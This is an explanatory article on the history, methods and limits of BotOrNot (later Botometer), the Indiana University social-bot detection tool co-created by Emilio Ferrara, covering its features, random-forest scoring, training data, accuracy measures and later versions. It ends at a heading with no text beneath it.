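# Emilio Ferrara and BotOrNot (later Botometer), a public tool for detecting social bots

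## What was BotOrNot, and what part did Emilio Ferrara play in it?

BotOrNot was a free web service that estimated how closely a Twitter account resembled known automated accounts. Researchers at Indiana University opened it in May 2014 and later renamed it Botometer. Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at Indiana at the time, and four co-authors wrote the paper that describes the system. He had moved to the University of Southern California (USC) by early 2016.

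BotOrNot took a few seconds to use. A visitor typed in a Twitter name, and the service fetched that account's recent tweets and recent tweets that mentioned it. It then computed more than a thousand features (numbers such as the account's age or the average time between its posts) and turned them into a bot score between 0 and 1. A higher score meant that the account looked more like the bots the researchers had used as training examples. The website also showed charts of the features behind the score (Davis, Varol and colleagues, *BotOrNot*, 2016). Visitors needed their own Twitter account because the service made its requests to Twitter on their behalf.

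A social bot is a social media account, run wholly or partly by software, that posts and interacts with people. Many are harmless. When BotOrNot came out, The Irish Times introduced the subject with Stealth Mountain, a bot that had corrected people's spelling of "sneak peek" more than 430,000 times. Other bots relay news or answer customers' questions. Even bots like these can do damage. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, false accusations circulated widely on Twitter, and *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) attributes this mostly to bots that retweeted posts without checking the source.

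### Why researchers worried about bots in 2014

Ferrara and his colleagues saw a new danger in bots, which could make it look as if many people endorsed a claim, whether or not it was true. False claims had circulated long before bots, and the researchers thought no algorithm could judge a claim's truth.

Their political example comes from the 2010 US midterm elections, when social bots promoted some candidates, attacked others, and posted thousands of links to fake news sites. Researchers call this astroturf, meaning fake grassroots support. Jacob Ratkiewicz and colleagues had described the campaigns in 2011. Those colleagues included the Indiana professors Filippo Menczer and Alessandro Flammini, who later worked on BotOrNot.

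The financial example is less certain. Shares in Cynk, a technology company, rose sharply in the summer of 2014. According to Ferrara and colleagues, bots made it look as if people were busily discussing the company, automatic trading programs picked this up and bought heavily, and Cynk's market value rose 200-fold to $5 billion before trading stopped. They cite a news story on the website Mashable. Writing alone a little later, in *Manipulation and abuse on social media*, Ferrara (2015) more carefully described "what seems to be" an orchestrated attempt to talk up the stock, whose price went from under $0.10 to over $20 a share. It is probably best to treat the bots' role as a plausible suspicion. The affair also came two months after BotOrNot opened, so it cannot have prompted the tool, although it can illustrate the researchers' worry.

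Nobody knew how common such accounts were, and Ferrara and colleagues admitted that estimates varied wildly. Twitter offered outsiders little help. It told The Irish Times that it did not comment on external tools, and Menczer told the newspaper that Twitter aimed to find bots and delete them secretly. He said his team had found plenty that Twitter had missed.

### The Truthy project, its funding and its critics

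BotOrNot came out of Truthy, an Indiana project led by Menczer that studied how information spreads through social media. Truthy's website opened in September 2010 and used Twitter data to identify memes (hashtags, phrases or links that people pass on) and flag suspicious ones. The Register (2010) reported that Menczer got the idea from a talk by Wellesley College researchers about a "Twitter bomb", a coordinated flood of tweets, that a conservative group had set off. Truthy's name plays on the comedian Stephen Colbert's word "truthiness". By 2014 the group had also studied the Occupy Wall Street movement, unrest in Turkey and how people's limited attention affects what they pass on. Bots fitted the project because they create the appearance of human communication, which is what the team said it meant by "truthy" in *The Truth about Truthy* (Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research,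 2014).

Most of the money came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to the university's press release of 6 May 2014, quoted at length by Price (2014) in *Indiana University Computer Scientists Develop Tool for Uncovering Bot-Controlled Twitter Accounts*, the team won slightly more than $2 million in 2012 for a proposal titled "Detecting Early Signature of Persuasion in Information Cascades". The grant covered more than BotOrNot. The proposal was about detecting organised persuasion campaigns on social media early, before they become indistinguishable from genuine enthusiasm, and the project's web page, the Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research's *Detecting Early Signature of Persuasion in Information Cascades (DESPIC)*, lists bot detection as the last of three milestones. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the James S. McDonnell Foundation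 also contributed.

The NSF grant drew political attacks on the researchers within four months of the launch. It was worth $919,917 and ran from July 2011. According to its public summary, reproduced by Grantome, a planned web service could "detect hate speech and subversive propaganda". On 25 August 2014 the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, reported that the government was building a database to track hate speech on Twitter. Two Fox News programmes covered the story that week, reaching nearly 3.5 million viewers by the estimate in Columbia Journalism Review's *How misinformation goes viral* (2014). In October Ajit Pai, a Republican member of the Federal Communications Commission, attacked the project in the Washington Post. Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, opened an investigation. In a November statement the House Science, Space, and Technology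 Committee (2014) quoted him as saying that the project's website "targeted conservative political comments".

Menczer told *Columbia Journalism Review* that the headlines were "completely false and fabricated" and that his team did not define hate speech, track anyone or keep a database. Jeffrey Mervis covered the dispute in *Science* on 3 November. A day later, five computing societies defended the researchers in a letter to Smith's committee, arguing that the tools mapped the flow of public tweets and could not make political judgements. The letter appears in the Computing Research Association's *Computing Community Weighs in on “Truthy” Controversy* (2014).

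The critics had a real, unfortunate sentence to quote, but it described something a future service might do. The group's work, which included more than 30 published papers by then, dealt with patterns of spread. The complaints collected in Physics Today's *Media furor confronts NSF-funded study of social-media dynamics* (2014) are about monitoring political speech, with no mention of the bot checker. Still, both main BotOrNot papers acknowledge the same NSF grant, so the tool shared the funding that was under attack. It also shared the group's staff. A Motherboard writer, who had used BotOrNot in July to report that Barack Obama was "probably a robot", complained that its creators now had to spend their time answering accusations.

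### Who built it

Ferrara had published with Menczer and Flammini since 2013. He was the first and corresponding author of *The Rise of Social Bots*, which he wrote with Onur Varol, Clayton Davis, Menczer and Flammini. The group posted the article online in July 2014, revised it in 2015 and published it in the magazine Communications of the ACM in July 2016.

Most of the article surveys bots and ways to detect them, with BotOrNot as one example. Some detectors look at who connects to whom. They assume that fake accounts cluster together because real people turn strangers away. But in a Facebook experiment by Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues, more than 20% of users accepted friend requests from anyone, and more than 60% accepted a request from someone with whom they shared a contact. Another method is to show each profile to several paid workers and take the majority's answer. This hardly ever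 mislabels a real user as a bot, but it may cost too much on a platform as large as Twitter, and it exposes personal information to the workers. BotOrNot is one of the systems that learn from examples of human and automated behaviour. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledged that such systems could not yet detect hacked accounts, or accounts that mixed human and automated behaviour.

The paper on the system itself lists its authors in a different order. Davis and Varol come first, with a note that they contributed equally, and Davis is the contact. Ferrara is third, with an address at USC's Information Sciences Institute, while the other four authors are at Indiana. His spring 2015 article still gave an Indiana address, so he moved to USC between that article and this paper, well after the launch.

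The 2014 press release names Flammini as principal investigator, the person formally in charge of the research, and he is the one who explains the work in it. An article in the student newspaper, the Indiana Daily Student's *Tool exposes fake Twitter accounts*, described Davis, then a doctoral student, as the developer of BotOrNot's web interface. Ferrara presented the tool at Indiana in January 2015, in a talk that shared the title *The Rise of Social Bots* with the article. His last slide thanked ten colleagues by name but didn't give their roles. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016), an account of a bot-finding contest that DARPA held in spring 2015, lists three Indiana researchers, Ferrara, Flammini and Menczer, among its lead authors. The Indiana project's team came third in the contest.

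USC Viterbi told the story more simply in a caption in its 2017 article *What's Going On*: "Emilio Ferrara and his team created the first free bot detection tool for Twitter." The article was prompted by the attention to Ferrara's study of bots in the 2016 presidential election. The caption is fair if "his team" means the team he belonged to. But a reader of a USC web page would more naturally take it to mean a group that Ferrara ran at USC, which would be wrong. Flammini and Menczer led the project, and the tool was two years old before any of its papers listed a USC address.

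These documents don't show who designed the features, trained the classifier or wrote most of the code. The web interface is the only component they credit to a particular person, Davis. The note about equal contributions suggests that Davis and Varol did the largest share of the work behind the 2016 paper, but it may not apply to the original build two years earlier. Ferrara was clearly a co-creator and the lead author of the article that first explained the tool to other researchers, but the evidence doesn't support calling him *the* creator.

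### From website to public API

At first BotOrNot was only a website. The team did not offer an API, which would have let programs request scores automatically, because it doubted that its servers could handle the load. Partly because of press coverage, people used the service about 18,000 times in its first eight months, or around 75 times a day.

The site occasionally went down. While fixing this, the team noticed that some internet addresses were sending far more requests than the rest, and it imposed rate limits. Davis and colleagues were surprised that the limits made the service more reliable and that total use went up. They then found that the heavy users had bypassed the web page and were calling the internal interface behind it. After a period of serving more than 8,000 requests a day, the team decided to permit this kind of access. On 11 December 2015 it announced a public API,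 which allowed up to 180 requests every 15 minutes.

Over the following month BotOrNot served more than 540,000 requests, which took its total since 2014 past one million. It averaged about 18,000 requests a day, about as many as it had served in its entire first eight months.

In April 2016, the team wrote in the Observatory on Social Media's *BotOrNot passes a million hits within a week of launch* (2016) that people had used the API over a million times in its first week. This conflicts with the lower count from Davis and colleagues unless "hits" and "requests" measure different things. The lower count seems safer because they give it with dates and a running total. Either way, most of this traffic came from scripts working through lists of accounts, so it is a poor guide to how many people used BotOrNot. The stored results covered more than 900,000 different accounts, so most requests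 were for an account nobody had checked before.

The Truthy group renamed itself the Observatory on Social Media in May 2016. Later that month it released code that connected the BotOrNot API to its archive of 70 billion public tweets, so users could pick a hashtag and see whether bots were keeping the conversation going (Observatory on Social Media, 2016).

Davis and colleagues wrote that they wanted BotOrNot to "lower the entry barrier for social media researchers, reporters, and enthusiasts". Without it, anyone who wanted to study bots would have had to set up their own classifier. With BotOrNot, a reporter could look up a single account on the website, and a researcher could check thousands with a short script. Davis and colleagues also suggested that someone build a browser add-on to fetch the report for any Twitter name on a page.

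Ferrara and colleagues claimed that BotOrNot was the first public interface for detecting social bots on Twitter, and still the only one when they wrote. The claim is about public access, since the same article describes several earlier detectors. Their survey covers the academic literature, and the claim looks sound for academic systems, but they could easily have missed a commercial checker that nobody had written a paper about.

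## How did BotOrNot decide whether an account was a bot?

To score an account, BotOrNot retrieved up to 200 of the account's latest tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it from Twitter. A server computed features from this data, ran them through seven classifiers and returned the scores. These limits kept the service quick, but Varol, Ferrara and colleagues acknowledged in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) that they also made the features noisier, because some were based on very little data.

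### From tweets to features

The features fell into six classes. Varol, Davis and colleagues, in *Bot-or-Not*, a poster from 2015, counted how many there were in each.

| Class | What the features describe | Example | Number in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The account's profile and settings | Number of digits in the screen name | 56 |
| Friends | The accounts it interacts with | Median number of followers among accounts that retweet it | 208 |
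| Network | Patterns of retweets, mentions and hashtags | Density of the links between its hashtags | 101 |
| Timing | When it posts | Average time between two consecutive tweets | 16 |
| Content | The wording of its tweets | Proportion of verbs in a tweet | 274 |
| Sentiment | The emotional tone of its tweets | Average happiness rating of the words | 226 |

"Friends" meant four groups: accounts that the account retweeted, accounts it mentioned, accounts that retweeted it, and accounts that mentioned it. Fetching the full list of followers would have taken too many requests to Twitter. In the hashtag network, two hashtags are linked if they appear in the same tweet, and density is the share of possible links that exist. An account that pasted the same block of hashtags into every tweet would have a very dense network. The happiness ratings came from a list of words with a score for each.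 No feature measured whether a tweet was true or well written.

The total was so large partly because many features were different summaries of the same data. Wherever the system had a whole set of values, such as all the gaps between an account's tweets, it computed eight statistics and treated each as a separate feature. Take an invented account with five gaps between its tweets, of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 minutes:

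- The minimum is 10, the maximum 60, the median 10 and the mean 20.
- The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the values are, is 20.
- The skewness, which measures how lopsided they are, is 1.5. It is positive because the one unusual gap is a long one.
- The kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values cause most of the spread, is 3.25.
- The entropy, which measures how unpredictable the values are, is about 0.72 bits.

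A bot that posted exactly every ten minutes would have a standard deviation and an entropy of zero, which is rare in people.

By 2017, the friends class included six sets of values for each of the four groups, such as the accounts' ages and numbers of followers. Calculating eight statistics for each set produced 192 features.

Reports differ on how many features BotOrNot used. The 2015 poster gives "over 800" (its feature classes add up to 881), while Varol and colleagues listed 1,150 in 2017. The team most likely kept adding features, although *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) gives 1,150 for the very first version as well, which is hard to reconcile with the poster.

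### How the trees voted

Each of the seven classifiers was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an account's features, ending in a label of bot or human. In training, an algorithm builds the tree by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates bots from humans. BotOrNot measured this separation with the Gini coefficient. If a share *p* of the accounts in a group are bots, the group's coefficient is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 when bots and humans are equally common and 0 when the group is all one kind. A good question therefore produces groups with low values.

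A single tree tends to learn chance patterns in its training data. A random forest reduces this problem by training each tree on a different random sample of the accounts and considering only a random subset of the features at each question. The trees then make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out when the trees vote.

Here is an invented example with five trees. The account is three weeks old, has no digits in its name, retweets constantly and posts at very regular intervals.

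| Tree | Questions and answers | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 90 days old? Yes. Mostly retweets? Yes. | Bot |
| 2 | Very regular gaps between tweets? Yes. | Bot |
| 3 | More than four digits in the name? No. Default profile picture? No. | Human |
| 4 | Mostly retweets? Yes. Do others often retweet it? No. | Bot |
| 5 | Varied vocabulary? Yes. | Human |

Three of the five trees classified the account as a bot, so its bot score is 0.6. The 2017 version had 100 trees, and real trees usually contain many more questions, but the score was still the fraction of trees that classified the account as a bot, as Yang and colleagues explained. A score of 0.6 did not mean a 60% chance that the account was a bot, although many users read it that way until the team changed the display in 2018.

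One random forest used all the features and produced the overall score. Six others each used one class of features. Their scores were meant to show users what looked unusual about an account, and were not averaged to produce the overall score. For example, an account might score high on timing and low on content if a person wrote the tweets and software posted them on a schedule.

BotOrNot gave a score rather than a yes or no, so users had to pick their own threshold for calling an account a bot. Elmas (2026) noted in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* that the service set no fixed cutoff, though people conventionally treated scores near 0 or 1 as confident.

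### The decoy accounts behind the training data

The first training data came from Texas A&M University. In *Seven Months with the Devils*, Lee, Eoff and Caverlee (2011) described running 60 decoy accounts on Twitter for seven months, ending in August 2010, and attracting about 36,000 other accounts. The idea was that a bot might follow a decoy blindly, but a person would have no reason to follow one.

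According to MIT Technology Review's *Phony Twitter Profiles Aim to Outwit Spammers*, the decoys drew their posts from a collection of 120,000 real tweets, so a single post could make sense even though the stream as a whole didn't. Ferrara and colleagues therefore overstated a little when they wrote that the decoys posted "nonsensical tweets with gibberish content". Azer Bestavros, a networking specialist, warned in the MIT Technology Review article that some of the accounts contacting a decoy might be legitimate.

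The BotOrNot team collected 5.6 million tweets from about 15,000 of the accounts that the decoys had caught and about 16,000 accounts labelled "human". Davis and colleagues called the bots "manually verified", which seems too generous. Clark, Williams and colleagues (2015), in *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text*, tested their own detector on the Texas A&M collection and pointed out that nobody had labelled its accounts one by one. The Texas A&M team had looked through groups of similar accounts by hand, but an account counted as a bot because it had followed a decoy. The "humans" were a random sample of accounts that Twitter had not suspended, which could include bots because Twitter allowed some automation, such as weather bots.

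Clark and colleagues then labelled 1,000 of the English-language accounts by hand. Their detector's accuracy rose from 84% on the original labels to 96% on the new ones. This suggests that the original collection, which BotOrNot was also trained on, had a fair number of wrong labels.

Lee and colleagues also had a different target from BotOrNot. They were trying to catch "content polluters", a term that covered spammers and accounts spreading malware. Many of these were surely automated, but a person can also spam by hand, and a harmless bot that posts the time every hour is not a polluter. So the first classifier learned to recognise the kind of account that followed decoys in 2010, a category that only partly overlaps with social bots. Later versions added data from other sources, but *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) still called many of the labels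 "at least questionable".

### What a score of 0.95 meant

Davis and colleagues tested the classifier with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the labelled accounts into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this with each part in turn, so they always tested it on accounts it had not been trained on. They reported an AUC of 0.95 in 2016, which means that the classifier would give a randomly chosen bot from this collection a higher score than a randomly chosen human about 95% of the time.

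Random forests outperformed the other methods the team tried, including single decision trees and logistic regression. Varol and colleagues found that user features alone, or content features alone, gave an AUC above 0.9, and that each of the other feature classes gave more than 0.8. Ten well-chosen features were enough to reach 0.9. Ferrara and colleagues reported that bots in the decoy data retweeted more than humans, wrote fewer replies and were retweeted less. The bots also had newer accounts and longer user names.

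Cross-validation tests the classifier on accounts from the same source as the training accounts, so it measures how well the classifier recognises more bots of the same kind, but not how well it would recognise bots that have changed. Davis and colleagues warned that 0.95 probably overestimated current performance because the training data was old. By then the decoys had been offline for more than five years.

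*The Rise of Social Bots* put the result differently, as "a detection accuracy above 95%", measured by AUROC (another name for AUC). Calling this "accuracy" is a mistake, or at least a very loose use of the word. Accuracy is the share of accounts labeled correctly, which depends on the threshold for calling an account a bot, while AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two humans score 0.1 and 0.2 and two bots score 0.3 and 0.4. Every bot scores above every human, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But a user who counts accounts above 0.5 as bots will label all four human, for an accuracy of 50%.

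The 2015 poster and the launch press release quoted by Price also describe AUC as accuracy. The poster reports 94% accuracy "measured by AUC", and the press release gave the figure as 0.95 "with 1.0 being perfect accuracy". The researchers named their measure each time, so specialists would have known what they meant. But a journalist could easily have concluded that BotOrNot was right about 19 accounts in 20, which nobody had shown.

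### A harder test

Varol and colleagues provided a better test in 2017. They monitored about 10% of public tweets for three months from October 2015 and picked out about 14 million English-language accounts that had posted at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 during those months. They scored all of them with the original classifier, divided the score range into tenths and drew 300 accounts at random from each tenth. These 3,000 accounts included far more uncertain cases than an ordinary sample would.

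The researchers and four volunteers then looked at the public profiles and labelled each account human, bot or undecided. They had examples but no precise rules, and they spent a little over half a minute on a typical account. The team dropped the undecided cases. The set it later used for training contains 1,747 humans and 826 bots, so the labellers judged only about a third of these accounts to be bots, although half of the original sample had scores above 0.5.

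When two people labelled the same account, they agreed 75% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The labellers' kappa was 0.41, which is usually considered moderate. The classifier, using a threshold of 0.5, agreed with the labellers 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.5.

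Varol and colleagues took these figures as grounds for "high confidence" in the labels, which seems optimistic. The sample was deliberately difficult, which would lower anyone's agreement, but if two people looking at the same profile disagree a quarter of the time, many of the labels are matters of opinion. Testing the classifier against such labels can't show exactly how often it was right.

With that caution, these were the results:

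| Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy data | Decoy data, by cross-validation | 0.95 |
| Decoy data | Hand-labelled accounts | 0.85 |
| Hand-labelled accounts | Hand-labelled accounts, by cross-validation | 0.89 |
| Both, merged | Both, merged, by cross-validation | 0.94 |

The drop from 0.95 to 0.85 bears out the warning about old data. Humans scored around 0.1 in both collections, so the main problem was the bots. Those from the decoy data typically scored around 0.9 and the newer ones around 0.6, even with a model that had trained on some of the newer accounts.

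Retraining on the merged data brought the AUC back to 0.94, but this can't be compared directly with the 0.85 because the merged test again included the older bots, which were easier to detect. The fairest figure in the table for the newer accounts alone is probably 0.89.

The paper also reports the share of accounts classified correctly. The original classifier was right about more than 90% of accounts with scores below 0.4, between 60% and 80% of those from 0.4 to 0.8, and more than 70% of those above 0.8, so low scores were more reliable than high ones. Varol and colleagues weighted these results by how common each score was among the 14 million accounts and arrived at an overall accuracy of 86%. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because most accounts belong to people. If 9% to 15% of the accounts were bots, as the same paper estimates, labelling every account "human" would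 have been right 85% to 91% of the time.

At the best threshold, the classifier labeled 15% of humans as bots and missed 11% of bots, assuming the labels people had assigned were correct. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 accounts were bots, it would catch 89 of them and wrongly label 135 humans as bots. The error rates might be lower among ordinary accounts, where fewer cases are borderline, but the example shows why a high score was weak evidence that any one account was a bot.

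Varol and colleagues went back to the accounts where the labellers and the classifier disagreed. Several kinds of human account tended to get high scores:

- People who had connected other apps to Twitter, so that posts from another platform appeared automatically.
- Unusually active people, who tended to retweet a lot.
- Organisations and promotional accounts, which several people might run with the help of scheduling software.
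- People who tweeted in more than one language.

The first and third of these are hard to call mistakes, since the accounts did automate some of their posts. The last was clearly a fault, because the content features relied on English. The team responded by adding a classifier that ignored language to the public service.

### Estimating how many accounts were bots

Varol and colleagues also used the 14 million scores to estimate how common bots were. For each version of the classifier, they tried many thresholds on labelled accounts and kept the most accurate one. Then they counted how many of the 14 million accounts scored above it.

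The estimated share of bots depended on the training data. A classifier trained only on the decoy data estimated that 9% of accounts were bots, or about 1.3 million. One trained only on the hand-labelled accounts gave an estimate as high as 15%, or about 2.1 million. Mixtures of the two datasets gave figures in between. The researchers attribute the lower estimate to the lack of recent, sophisticated bots in the decoy data, which led the classifier trained on it to miss many of them.

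The much-quoted estimate that 9% to 15% of accounts were bots comes from classifiers trained on labels that reflected different ideas of what a bot is. The range is the gap between their results, not a margin of error, and a third set of labels could have given a number outside it. The estimate applies only to English-language accounts that tweeted about once a day or more. Twitter had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2014 that 5% to 8.5% of its users were bots, but that was a share of its whole user base, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

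Varol and colleagues thought even 15% might be too low, because the best bots could have fooled the labellers. They may be right, but false positives inflate the estimate, and the paper doesn't subtract them. If a classifier wrongly flagged only 5% of the humans, those people would make up about half of a 9% estimate.

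## How did BotOrNot become Botometer, and what remains of it?

BotOrNot became Botometer between May 2016 and May 2017. The Observatory on Social Media still called it BotOrNot in messages to its mailing list in May 2016. On 26 May 2017 the team uploaded a new package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and PyPI's *botometer 1.0* (2017) describes it as "Botometer (formerly BotOrNot)". The page for the old package, PyPI's *botornot 0.3*, now directs users to the new one.

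The team replaced BotOrNot's original classifier on 3 May 2016, before renaming the tool Botometer, and used the replacement under both names until May 2018. They then released two more full versions and a faster, simpler one.

| Version | Launched | Main change | AUC in cross-validation | Ferrara a co-author of its paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BotOrNot) | May 2014 | Original system | 0.95 | Yes |
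| 2 | May 2016 | Newer training accounts | 0.94 | Yes |
| 3 | May 2018 | More kinds of bot, new features, clearer scores | 0.97 | Yes |
| 4 | September 2020 | A classifier for each kind of bot | 0.99 | No |
| BotometerLite | September 2020 | Profile data only, for speed | | No |

The AUC figures come from different collections of accounts, so they don't show how much better the tool became at any one task.

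Version 2 dealt with the age of the decoy data by adding the accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled by hand.

### More kinds of bot

By 2018 the training data was too narrow as well as too old. For version 3, the team added datasets from other researchers, including about 11,000 spam bots and 22,000 bots that promoted pornography. It also bought 1,088 fake followers (accounts that companies sell to make a customer look popular) and collected 5,970 celebrity accounts as examples of humans. Kai-Cheng Yang, first author on the version 3 paper, labelled by hand another 529 accounts that came from user feedback.

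The number of features rose from 1,150 to 1,209. Some of the new ones were meant to detect signs of organised propaganda, such as an account that gave its time zone as the eastern United States while most of its followers seemed to be on Moscow time. Others were meant to detect accounts that posted heavily and then deleted their tweets. For example, if a five-year-old account's total works out at one tweet a day, but it has posted 500 a day for the last two days, it may well have deleted earlier bursts.

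Yang and colleagues also tested whether the classifier could recognise kinds of bot that were missing from its training data, by training models on larger and larger collections of accounts and testing them on collections they had left out. The models generally did worse on the unfamiliar accounts, although they did better on humans and on bots that resembled those in the training data. Adding the pornography bots to the training data made the biggest difference, because those bots tweeted very little and had realistic profiles. Adding new kinds of bot didn't make the models noticeably worse at detecting the old ones. So retraining worked, but somebody had to find and label examples of each new kind of bot first.

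The upgrade also connected Botometer to Hoaxy, a search engine that shows how stories from low-credibility sources spread on Twitter, according to the Observatory on Social Media's *Three new tools to study and counter online disinformation* (2018).

### Why 0.3 did not mean 30%

The raw score was the share of decision trees that classified the account as a bot, but many users took a score of 0.3 to mean a 30% chance that the account was a bot, or thought that software wrote 30% of its posts. The team put an explanation on the website, but the confusion continued.

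Another problem was that most raw scores fell near the middle of the range. A visitor who looked up one account couldn't know this, and would usually have thought the classifier was unsure about it.

Version 3 therefore recalibrated the scores with Platt scaling. This method fits an S-shaped curve to the training data and uses it to convert each raw score into an estimate of the share of accounts with that score that were bots. For example, if 80 of every 100 training accounts with a raw score near 0.6 were bots, a raw score of 0.6 would become about 0.8. The curve always rises, so the accounts stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change.

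The website then multiplied the result by five, so 0.8 appeared as 4 out of 5. This made the score look less like a probability, which made sense because the calibrated score was a probability only for a population with the same mix of bots and humans as the training data. Yang and colleagues describe that mix as roughly half and half, although the collections they list contain almost two bots for every human. Bots were much rarer on Twitter, so a calibrated score of 0.8 there meant a much lower chance than 80% that an account was a bot.

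Between August and October 2018, the team surveyed visitors to the website and received 731 usable answers. More than a third of respondents used Botometer at least weekly. Over 80% thought it was accurate, and over 80% found the scores easy to understand. The researchers acknowledged that respondents had selected themselves and tended to be active users. People who distrusted the tool had little reason to visit its website. Respondents could also find the scores easy to understand while misreading them, for example by taking 4 out of 5 to mean an 80% chance that an account is a bot.

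In the survey, occasional users worried more about false positives (humans classed as bots), perhaps because many of them were checking their own accounts. Frequent users worried more about bots that the tool missed. For instance, an advertiser checking a celebrity's followers might not want to pay for fake ones.

Most requests to Botometer came through its API rather than the website, where the new display appeared. In 2018 the service handled more than 250,000 requests a day, while the website had a little over 500 daily visits. The API still supplied the raw scores alongside the new ones.

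### The Complete Automation Probability

Version 3 also introduced a number that people could read as a probability. The team named it the Complete Automation Probability, or CAP. It combines an account's score with an estimate of how common bots are, using Bayes' rule:

P(bot | *S*) = P(bot) × P(*S* | bot) / P(*S*)

Here P(bot | *S*) is the chance that an account with score *S* is a bot, which is what the user wants to know. P(bot) is the prior, the share of all accounts that are bots. P(*S* | bot) measures how often bots get that score, and P(*S*) measures how often accounts in general do. The last of these depends on the prior too:

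P(*S*) = P(*S* | bot) × P(bot) + P(*S* | human) × (1 − P(bot))

Suppose a score is four times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts are bots, an account with that score has an 80% chance of being a bot. If only 15% are bots, the chance is 0.15 × 4 / (0.15 × 4 + 0.85), or about 41%. If 9% are bots, the chance is about 28%.

The researchers used the labelled accounts to find out how often bots and humans got each score. The classifier's scores came in steps, which left jumps in the data, so the researchers fitted smooth curves. They used 40th-degree polynomials because the Beta distribution, the usual choice for values between 0 and 1, fitted badly.

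They set the prior at 15%, the top of the 9% to 15% range that Varol and colleagues had estimated with the tool's own classifier. The correction was therefore partly circular, because false positives that inflated the estimate would have inflated every CAP too. The CAP also depended on bots on Twitter getting scores like those of the bots in the training data, which was doubtful for newer bots. Yang and colleagues recognised that a sample of suspicious accounts would need a higher prior, but Botometer used 15% for every account.

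Even so, the CAP was an improvement, because ignoring the prior can be badly misleading. If 150 of 1,000 accounts are bots and the error rates from the 2017 test apply, the classifier flags on average 133.5 bots (0.89 × 150) and 127.5 humans (0.15 × 850), so only about 51% of the 261 flagged accounts are bots.

A classifier's precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots. It is easy to confuse with the error rates, and the team once did so in *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial for social scientists. The tutorial discusses an account with a raw score of 0.96 and a CAP of 90%. By then the CAP covered all accounts with a given score or higher, so 10% of the accounts at or above 0.96 would be human. The tutorial calls this "a false positive rate of 10%", but a false positive rate is the share of all human accounts that the classifier flags. In the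 illustration above, the false positive rate is 15%, while 49% of flagged accounts are human.

The false positive rate can also be lower than the share of humans among flagged accounts. Suppose a threshold of 0.96 catches only half of the 150 bots. The classifier then flags 75 bots and about 8 humans. Humans make up 10% of the flagged accounts, but the false positive rate is about 1%. A researcher who read the tutorial's 10% as the false positive rate would think the classifier wrongly flagged ten times as many people as it did.

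### Version 4: a classifier for each kind of bot

Adding more kinds of bot to the training data made it harder for a single classifier to tell bots from humans. Human accounts tend to resemble one another, but a fake follower that hardly tweets has little in common with a spammer that tweets constantly. In CNetS's *Botometer V4* (2020), the Indiana team announced the Ensemble of Specialized Classifiers, a new design made up of several random forests, one for each kind of bot and one for humans.

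The system combined the forests' decisions according to the confidence of each. A forest specialized in fake followers could therefore identify a fake follower even if the account looked nothing like a spammer. Mohsen Sayyadiharikandeh and four colleagues described the method in a 2020 conference paper.

The website replaced its old subscores, which had covered classes of features such as timing and sentiment, with scores for six kinds of bot:

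- Astroturf: political bots, and accounts that joined mass-following schemes and systematically deleted their posts.
- Fake followers.
- Financial: bots that posted with cashtags, which are like hashtags for stocks and cryptocurrencies.
- Self-declared: bots from botwiki.org, a public list of bots.
- Spammers.
- Other: bots that people had labelled by hand or reported to the team.

This probably gave users a more helpful answer, because they can check a claim like "this account resembles known fake followers" more easily than a high score for the timing of its tweets.

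The new design pushed scores towards both ends of the range, so a score of 0.6 from version 4 didn't mean the same as 0.6 from version 3. In the 2022 tutorial, Yang and colleagues warned that results from different versions were usually not comparable, which matters for anyone following an account or a debate over several years.

Version 4 reached an AUC of 0.99 in five-fold cross-validation. The training data in the tutorial comprises 14 collections, with about 38,000 bots and 26,000 humans, and no longer includes the decoy accounts from 2010. Nearly half of the bots came from a single collection of pornography bots, and more than a fifth of the humans were celebrities. These two groups are presumably not very hard to tell apart. The announcement also reported that version 4 did better than version 3 on accounts outside the training data, which would be more impressive, but it gave no figures.

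Yang and colleagues wrote that Botometer sometimes struggled with inactive accounts, and that its accuracy might fall for accounts in other languages or with new patterns of behaviour. They also pointed out that the training collections could contradict each other, because different people had labelled them by different standards.

### BotometerLite and the problem of speed

Researchers often wanted to check millions of accounts, but Botometer was too slow, mostly because Twitter limited how fast anyone could fetch tweets. With one set of access credentials, a researcher could check at most 43,200 accounts a day, so a million accounts would take more than three weeks.

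BotometerLite avoided the limit by using only profile data, which Twitter supplied far more quickly than tweets. It could check about 8.6 million accounts a day. Twitter also attached a copy of the author's profile to every tweet it supplied, so researchers who had saved old tweets could score the accounts as they were when they tweeted, without requesting more data from Twitter.

BotometerLite's developers chose its training data selectively because some collections contradicted others. They tried every combination of eight collections and judged the resulting classifiers by cross-validation, performance on held-out collections, and agreement with the main Botometer. The classifier they chose was trained on five of the eight. Yang and colleagues still recommended Botometer version 4 where it was practical, since BotometerLite might be less accurate on some kinds of bot.

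By 2020 the API was no longer entirely free. The team allowed 2,000 free requests a day and charged $1 for each additional thousand, while BotometerLite required a $50 monthly subscription. CNetS explained that the fees covered a tiny part of its costs and would discourage people from opening several accounts to get around the free limit. Anyone with a Twitter account could still use the website for free.

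### Ferrara's part after 2016

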